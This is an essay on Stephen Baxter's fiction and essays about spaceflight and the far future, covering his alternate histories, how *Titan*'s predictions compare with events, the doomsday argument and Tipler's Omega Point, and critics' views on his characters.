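The mission succeeds, and a human being stands in the dry river valley of Mangala Vallis. But NASA gives up most of what it really did after 1969. It makes fewer Moon landings than the six that took place, never builds the Shuttle, and knows little about the outer planets because it has given up probes such as Voyager to pay for Mars. Cutting Moon landings from the end of the Apollo programme removes the most productive ones. Bradshaw notes that the last three produced about 75 per cent of the programme's exploration time and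 rock samples, and 95 per cent of the distance covered, because those crews stayed longer and had a rover.

Once the crew has landed, there is no money for a second expedition. Bradshaw calls the achievement "a glorious dead end", and this is the strongest part of Baxter's case. A programme that reaches Mars for the same sort of reason Apollo reached the Moon is likely to stop for the same reason. Even so, Baxter writes about NASA's engineers with great affection, and in *Reactor* he calls the book a homage to an adventure that shaped his life.

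He tried other points of departure in short stories. "Prospero One", written with Bradshaw, gives Britain its own astronauts in the world of *Voyage*. "War Birds" came out in December 1997, a month before "alt.space", and is much darker. According to the entry *Baxter, Stephen. "War Birds"* in Uchronia, an online catalogue of alternate histories, Apollo 11 explodes on the Moon after an apparent Soviet attack. The United States turns the Shuttle into a military project, and by 1997 nuclear weapons have made the Earth almost uninhabitable. The story won the BSFA award for short fiction.

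### *Titan* as a forecast

In *Titan*, published in August 1997, Baxter uses the same knowledge of NASA to imagine the future. Apart from a far-future ending, the novel is set between 2004 and the mid-2010s, so readers can now compare its predictions with events. A group at NASA assembles a last mission from old Apollo and Shuttle parts and sends a crew on a one-way, seven-year journey to Saturn's moon Titan, where the Huygens probe has found possible signs of life. Baxter called the novel "an angry book", and some readers hated it.

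| In *Titan* | What happened | Evidence available in 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| NASA loses the shuttle *Columbia* | *Columbia* broke up on re-entry on 1 February 2003, killing all seven aboard | NASA's own safety statistics, and *Columbia*'s age |
| The Shuttle programme shuts down | Flights resumed in 2005 and ended in July 2011 | The likely effect of a second disaster |
| China launches astronauts | Yang Liwei orbited the Earth on 15 October 2003 | China had launched satellites since 1970 |
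| The military dominates American spaceflight | The US Space Force dates from December 2019, but NASA still explores | The Air Force had a Space Command from 1982, and calls for American control of space were growing |
| A right-wing president leads a near-theocracy that suppresses science | Bradshaw counts the presidency as a success, but no American government has denied that the Earth orbits the Sun | Little for the theocracy |
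| Huygens finds hints of life | The probe landed in January 2005 and found no life | None, as the probe had not left the Earth |
| Astronauts travel to Titan | Nobody has gone beyond the Moon | None |

Baxter's most famous forecast is the loss of *Columbia*, which he told Bradshaw he based on NASA's safety figures and on *Columbia* being the oldest shuttle. His reasoning about risk was sound. NASA had lost one shuttle, *Challenger*, in the eighty-odd flights before *Titan* appeared, which suggests a risk of roughly 1 in 100 per flight. At that rate, the chance of at least one more loss in the fifty or so flights that followed was 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent, high enough to make a disaster reasonable to include in a novel.

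Baxter was partly lucky to name the right shuttle. The fleet had four, and a piece of foam destroyed *Columbia* by hitting its wing during launch, which had little to do with its age. He had also named a different shuttle the year before. In "In the MSOB", a story printed directly after "Rusting Gantries" in Interzone, the last surviving moonwalker is dying in a nursing home, and the shuttle that "tore itself up" on landing is *Atlantis*. In the same story, Russia lets the space station Mir fall back to Earth, which happened in 2001. Nobody in the story flies even in low orbit any more, but crews have lived on the International Space Station since 2000.

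The successes in *Titan* mostly concern things that were already under way or had happened before: an ageing fleet, a risk that NASA had measured, a rival country with its own rockets. The failures are larger and matter more to the plot. Baxter has the whole country turn against science and then has a dying NASA launch the most ambitious flight in history. Bradshaw finds the launch hard to believe except as the last reflex of an agency about to disappear. By the standard of "alt.space" it is a serious fault, because the novel lacks a force strong enough to get the journey funded.

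### Going back to the Moon

Baxter observed in 1998 that few people felt any urgency about returning to the Moon. As of December 2026, nobody has landed there for fifty-four years, although the Artemis II crew flew around it in spring 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *NASA Names Artemis III Crew, Eyes 2027 Moon Landing*). NASA (2026) plans to send the four astronauts of Artemis III into low Earth orbit in 2027 to test systems for later landings and practise meeting and docking with commercial lunar landers. Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026) puts the launch in the middle of the year.

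Baxter's remark therefore held up for most of three decades, but it describes the present less well. China aims to land its own astronauts by 2030, and American politicians talk openly of getting there first. This new rivalry has done more to revive lunar flight than the pleasure of exploring has, as "alt.space" would lead readers to expect.

In "Rusting Gantries", Baxter suggested that Robert Heinlein, who had imagined private money paying for the first Moon flight, might yet prove right in the near future. That prediction has come partly true. The private companies SpaceX and Blue Origin are building Moon landers, but NASA is their customer and pays much of the cost.

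### The other space and craft essays

Much less is on record about the remaining essays. "America's Moon" was originally titled "Moon Believers", which suggests that it deals with enthusiasts for lunar travel as much as with the Moon. "Building New Worlds", "Landscapes", "The Frontier" and "Gadget Stories" appeared in magazines for writers, so they probably give practical advice.

Baxter discussed some of the same ideas in his 2010 interview for the BSFA's *Vector 265*. He said that ever since *Raft* he had tried to show societies shaped by their surroundings. He also thought that Roman Britain was probably as alien to us as whatever people will have built on Mars by the year 3000, and that historical and futuristic settings therefore pose similar problems for a writer.

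In the same interview he explained how he came to write *Ark* (2009), about a space voyage lasting forty years. He had been reading about Mars500, an experiment in which volunteers lived in a sealed mock spacecraft, and watching the television show *Big Brother*. He imagined competitive young cadets fighting for places on a ship and then being stuck in it together. They needed a reason to leave Earth, so he invented a flood that covers all the land, and the flood grew into a separate novel.

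Baxter was still working as he had on *Voyage*, starting with the flight and looking for a cause big enough to justify it, but the causes had become much more drastic. In *Voyage*, Kennedy's appeal is enough to start the fifteen-year Mars project. In *Moonseed* (1998), NASA improvises a Moon flight in a few months because an alien technology is destroying the Earth, and in *Ark* the crew leaves because there will soon be no dry land.

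## How Baxter reasons about the far future and the end of humanity

In the late 1990s, Baxter was asking how long humanity could last and what might become of the universe afterwards. These questions are larger in scale than the disaster in *Flood* and *Ark*, where the world's dry land disappears within a few decades. Judging by its title, "All Aboard for the Eschaton!" is the piece in *Omegatropic* where he is most likely to answer them.

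### The Eschaton talks and the title story

The essay's text has not appeared outside the book, and no account of what Baxter said in Barcelona or Stevenage has been found. *Premio UPC Win* (1998), a press release from the Canadian novelist Robert J. Sawyer, confirms that Baxter gave the Barcelona keynote. The university, UPC, has posted the text of the lecture Sawyer gave there a year later, *conferencia 1999* (1999), so the same archive may hold a copy of Baxter's.

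Baxter's novel *Manifold: Time* came out in August 1999, three months after the Stevenage talk, and features a company called Eschatology, Inc. The novel may well share ideas with the essay, but it isn't evidence of what the essay contains. The nearest thing to a record of his views is Tanya Brown's interview on his official website. She interviewed him at the Stevenage convention and asked much the same questions again by email.

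Brown asked why his books had become gloomier. Baxter replied that optimism and pessimism are "a question of timescale". Predicting extinction in five years is plainly pessimistic, but giving humanity five million years sounds optimistic until one remembers that the universe will last trillions of times longer, or perhaps for ever. He thought the next century was probably the bottleneck, because population, food production and water use were all trending in the wrong direction. But if people got through it and began to move off the Earth, he saw no limit to what they could do.

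*Deep Future* (2001) grew out of Baxter's library talks, where audiences asked about global warming and Mars as often as about his novels. He researched these subjects so he could answer sensibly, wrote up some of the research for science magazines, and then went on to books. In the Vector interview (2011), he calls *Deep Future* a sweep through "possible future histories". The plural means he was laying out alternatives rather than forecasting one outcome.

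The story "Omegatropic" is as obscure as the essay. Locus traces it to a progress report, a leaflet for people who had booked for the Novacon convention, but no plot summary has surfaced, and neither has any explanation of the title by Baxter. Two meanings of "omega" in cosmology could fit. Cosmologists use the letter for the density of the universe relative to the density at which gravity could just halt the expansion. The physicist Frank Tipler had also been writing since the 1980s about an "Omega Point" at the end of time. Baxter, a mathematician who wrote about the fate of the universe, would have known both, but which he meant is a guess.

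### The doomsday argument

*Manifold: Time* opens in 2010. Reid Malenfant, an entrepreneur who wants to mine the asteroids, meets the mathematician Cornelius Taine of Eschatology, Inc., who tells him that humanity will be extinct in about 200 years. Taine bases this on the doomsday argument rather than on any particular war or plague. The physicist Brandon Carter devised the argument in the 1980s, and the philosopher John Leslie defended it in *The End of the World* (1996).

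Suppose that 60 billion people have been born so far. A baby born today is then roughly number 60 billion in the order of births. If she is like a random pick from everyone who will ever live, there is a 95 per cent chance that she is not among the first 5 per cent. In that case 60 billion is more than one-twentieth of the total, N:

60 billion > 0.05 × N, so N < 1.2 trillion

At most 1.14 trillion births remain, which is about 8,800 years' worth at 130 million a year. Demographers usually put past births at over 100 billion, and a past total of 100 billion gives about 14,600 years. Both periods are very short by the standards of deep time but far longer than 200 years.

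David Langford's review, Ansible's *Time (Manifold 1)*, calls the 200-year figure "wisely unexplained". With steady births it would be a feeble prediction. Two centuries would add 26 billion people, for a total of 86 billion, and the same reasoning gives only a 30 per cent chance that humanity ends by then. The likeliest missing assumption is growth:

| Yearly growth in births | Years until 1.14 trillion more births |
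|---|---|
| None | 8,800 |
| 1.3 per cent | about 365 |
| 2 per cent | about 260 |
| 2.8 per cent | about 200 |

The world's population was growing by about 1.3 per cent a year in 1999, and its fastest growth, in the 1960s, was a little over 2 per cent. Growth of 2.8 per cent for two centuries would raise births to over 30 billion a year, which the Earth could not support. Such growth is less implausible in a novel about settling space. Bookmate's blurb for *Time* adds that leaving the Earth will not save us. This follows from the argument, because the limit is on births and a species that fills other planets reaches it sooner. Baxter may have calculated his figure another way, but he needed to assume similarly rapid growth.

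In *Deep Time*, a lecture given at Westminster Abbey in May 2001, the University of Liverpool philosopher Stephen Clark (2001) explains the argument with an example in which the population grows. He imagines blindfolded people in a series of rooms holding five, fifty, five hundred and so on. However many rooms there are, about nine-tenths of the people are in the last one. Anyone who takes off the blindfold in the room of five hundred should therefore suspect that there is no room of five thousand. The world's population rose about tenfold in the three centuries before 1999, from roughly 600 million to 6 billion. If another tenfold rise would take about as long, Clark's example also points to an end within a few centuries.

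### Objections and replies

Langford objects that any future containing humanity requires someone to be alive now, so our being here is unsurprising. A defender of the argument can agree that somebody has to be early, but reply that very few people in a long-lived species are, so those who assume they are early will usually be mistaken. The method is also bound to fail for some people, such as the first three billion humans, who would each have wrongly set the limit at 60 billion or less.

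Another difficulty is choosing the reference class, the group from which the baby is supposed to be a random pick. If it contains only *Homo sapiens*, the class could end because our descendants had evolved into something else. If it contains every thinking being, the calculation cannot begin, because nobody knows how many have already lived. Leslie's side replies that an early place is improbable in any reasonable class. That may be true, but the date and the meaning of "doom" still depend on the class. *Time* illustrates the problem. Malenfant sends genetically enhanced squid to an asteroid, and they colonise the whole asteroid belt. At the end, they are still fleeing the disaster that destroys humanity.

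The most technical objection to the doomsday argument is that a person's existence is itself evidence of a large population. Suppose humanity's total is equally likely to be 200 billion or 200 trillion. The chance of being number 60 billion is 1 in 200 billion in the first case and 1 in 200 trillion in the second, so learning one's number makes the smaller total 1,000 times more likely than the larger. But a larger population also gives each possible person 1,000 times as many chances to exist. If that counts as evidence, the odds return to even, which cancels the doomsday argument.

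The philosopher Nick Bostrom replied that this solution has a strange consequence. If two theories of the universe fit every observation equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many observers, a philosopher could be almost certain of the one with more observers without doing an experiment. Philosophers still disagree about which conclusion is harder to accept.

Clark does not discuss either of these problems. He thinks only two objections have much force. The first is that if the future is open, there is not yet any fact about how many people will live, and so no total to pick from. He answers that an open future gives no reason to expect survival either. The second is that if the number of people is infinite, everyone is early and nobody should be surprised. He answers that an infinite total is unlikely. This is the weaker of his two answers, and he gives little argument for it.

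When Langford asked him, Baxter said he does not take the doomsday argument seriously. His interview with Brown supports this, since he talks there of a future without limits among the stars, which is the future the argument makes least likely. His own worries, about food and water, concern things that could actually kill people. The doomsday argument gives a date for the end of humanity but no cause, so Baxter had to invent one.

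In the novel, Baxter gives humanity two futures. In the first, people spread through the universe and survive almost to the end of time, but they are dissatisfied with the result and decide to change history. They send a lump of extremely dense quark matter back in time to a group of brilliant children whom frightened adults have been persecuting. The children use it to set off a cataclysm at about the time Taine predicted. Baxter told Brown that humanity sacrifices itself to make a better universe for later races, "our metaphorical children". Taine's prediction comes true because someone chooses to fulfil it, so the outcome doesn't support the statistics behind it.

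### Tipler's Omega Point

Langford notes that the first of those futures draws a good deal on the work of the physicist Freeman Dyson. In 1979 Dyson argued that life in an ever-expanding universe might survive indefinitely on a limited store of energy by thinking more and more slowly and hibernating for long periods. Baxter's characters travel through a series of wormholes and see their descendants harness stars, then galaxies, then black holes after everything else has gone dark.

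Tipler needed the opposite kind of universe. In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), he assumed that the expansion would stop and the universe would collapse. Life would have spread everywhere, and would steer the collapse so that space shrank faster in some directions than in others. The resulting temperature differences would supply ever more energy, letting computers run ever faster. If one step of a calculation takes half a second, the next a quarter, the next an eighth and so on, infinitely many steps fit into one second. Minds could therefore have endless experience before the final moment, which Tipler called the Omega Point. With unlimited computing power, they could also resurrect the dead by simulating everyone who had ever lived.

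In 1998 two teams of astronomers reported that distant exploding stars were fainter, and so further away, than they would have been if gravity were slowing the universe's expansion. This meant the expansion was speeding up. Unless whatever drives the acceleration weakens or reverses, the universe will never collapse, so Tipler's scheme cannot begin. Tipler later suggested that life might cancel the acceleration, though that would be very difficult.

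Baxter dismissed Tipler that same summer in "Exotic Luna", in Vector, without mentioning the exploding stars. He discusses a William Barton novel in which everyone comes back to life in a physical body that heals from any injury. He calls the theology child-like and says that his Catholic schooling gave him a much more sophisticated idea of eternity. He concludes that Barton's book perhaps only shows up "the essential absurdity of Tipler's projections". Baxter is objecting to this kind of afterlife, so his objection would stand even if the universe were going to collapse.

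Baxter has still used endings that resemble Tipler's, but he leaves out the happy ending. SF Encyclopedia's account of the Xeelee Sequence points to its entry on the Omega Point, because the books hint that the minds able to understand the universe may eventually extend as far as it does. Clark observes that in *Time* the final intelligence may have good reason to despair, and concludes that such a being could not be God.

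### Clark on stories about the end

Clark's lecture is about whether deep time should affect how people live. Besides the doomsday argument and the Omega Point, he considers what he calls presentism, the view that stories about the beginning or end of the world are really about everyday life now. On this view, the Last Judgement is an image of sudden insight or guilt, and nobody has to expect it to happen.

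Clark thinks presentism has a point but rests on a mistake. The particular futures that science fiction writers describe are false, but their underlying theme, that the world is far larger and older than human affairs, is true. A reader who turns it all into metaphor avoids thinking about that. Clark also doubts that anyone could tell whether Omega had already resurrected us. If it had, we would be living among all the humans who have ever lived, and being "early" would no longer be a reason to expect disaster.

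Baxter tends to read other writers' fiction as a reflection of the time they wrote it. For example, he reads a falling Moon in a 1939 novel as the coming war. The same approach partly works on his own fiction. He told Brown that turning forty gave him a clear sense of his own mortality and "a huge stab of pessimism", and that he grew up expecting a nuclear war to kill everyone. In the Vector interview, he describes the *Flood* and *Northland* books as more or less metaphorical reflections on climate change.

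Baxter means his timescales literally. Working on *Evolution* (2002) taught him that three million years is too short to turn a cormorant into a penguin, while sixty million can turn a squirrel-like animal into an elephant or a whale. In his early books he had written happily about wars lasting a million years. When he returned to the Xeelee in the *Destiny's Children* novels, he tried to work out what such a war would involve. The oldest known fossils of *Homo sapiens* are only about 300,000 years old, so a government fighting for a million years would have to stop its own soldiers from evolving into something else. The idea came partly from a visit to Churchill's underground war rooms in London, but Baxter used biology to decide what could happen. A reader who took the story only as a comment on modern war would miss the part he had worked hardest on.

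### Whether human characters can carry the story

Clark calls *Time* a serious attempt to think about deep time but finds little in it about ordinary people. He complains that Baxter assumes everyone hates and fears what they cannot control, and that the most sympathetic character is a squid. Langford also thinks the squid outshine the human characters, although he finds the humans more convincing than those in Baxter's earlier books.

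Gary K. Wolfe, whom Baxter named in 1999 as probably his favourite critic, examines the problem in *Vector*. The published timeline of the Xeelee Sequence covers some twenty billion years and mentions only one person, the engineer Michael Poole. He is mainly there as a witness, because a novelist needs someone to see the end of the universe in order to describe it. Wolfe thinks *Coalescent* (2003) may be the turning point, because its family story matters as much as its history.

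Wolfe then compares three later short stories. "Turing's Apples" (2008) combines a quarrel between two brothers with a message from the stars, but he thinks the two halves stay largely separate. In "No More Stories" (2007), a man visits his dying mother, who turns out to be part of a post-human mind, and this undoes the family drama. Wolfe prefers "Last Contact" (2007), in which the accelerating expansion of the universe will tear the Earth apart on 14 October. A mother and her astrophysicist daughter talk in the garden about weeds, children and the date, and Baxter keeps both their everyday life and the catastrophe in view throughout.

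Other contributors to the issue doubt that scale is simply a fault. Adam Roberts argues that readers are meant to feel unable to take in the whole, as in older theories of the sublime, and that Baxter produces this feeling by assembling novels from separate stories. Jonathan McCalmont reads the Xeelee books as a series of failed attempts to matter to the universe, after which people can find meaning only in one another. Both readings explain the effect of the books, but they don't make thin characters more interesting, and McCalmont himself calls the human drama in *Flux* ill-conceived.

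Niall Harrison offers a more practical defence, using the example of *Evolution*, which runs from small mammals among the dinosaurs to our remote descendants 500 million years from now. No character could survive more than one of its nineteen episodes, so the narrator's modern voice holds the book together. Individuals still matter, and Baxter shows one mother's grief giving rise to a habit of mind that will shape human history. In an episode set 60,000 years ago, a woman whose son has died of an illness decides that someone must have caused it, and she kills the person she blames. Soon she imagines intentions behind rivers, animals and the sun.

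Baxter's own answer is close to Wolfe's. He says "Last Contact" is on the surface about the end of the universe, but at its core about the relationship between a mother and daughter. He says his interest in how people react has deepened over the years. *Ark* takes place largely inside a sealed ship and *Stone Spring* (2010) among people who built no pyramids, so he had to rely on the characters for long stretches, with few special effects.

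Baxter still writes on the larger scale. Letson (2022), in *Russell Letson Reviews The Thousand Earths by Stephen Baxter*, describes a novel with two strands. One follows a traveller named Hackett, and each of his voyages takes him many times further into the future than the last. The other follows Mela, whose society is breaking up. Baxter based her story partly on real upheavals such as the Trail of Tears, the forced removal of Native Americans in the 1830s. The novel again gives the cosmic story and the human one separate leading characters.
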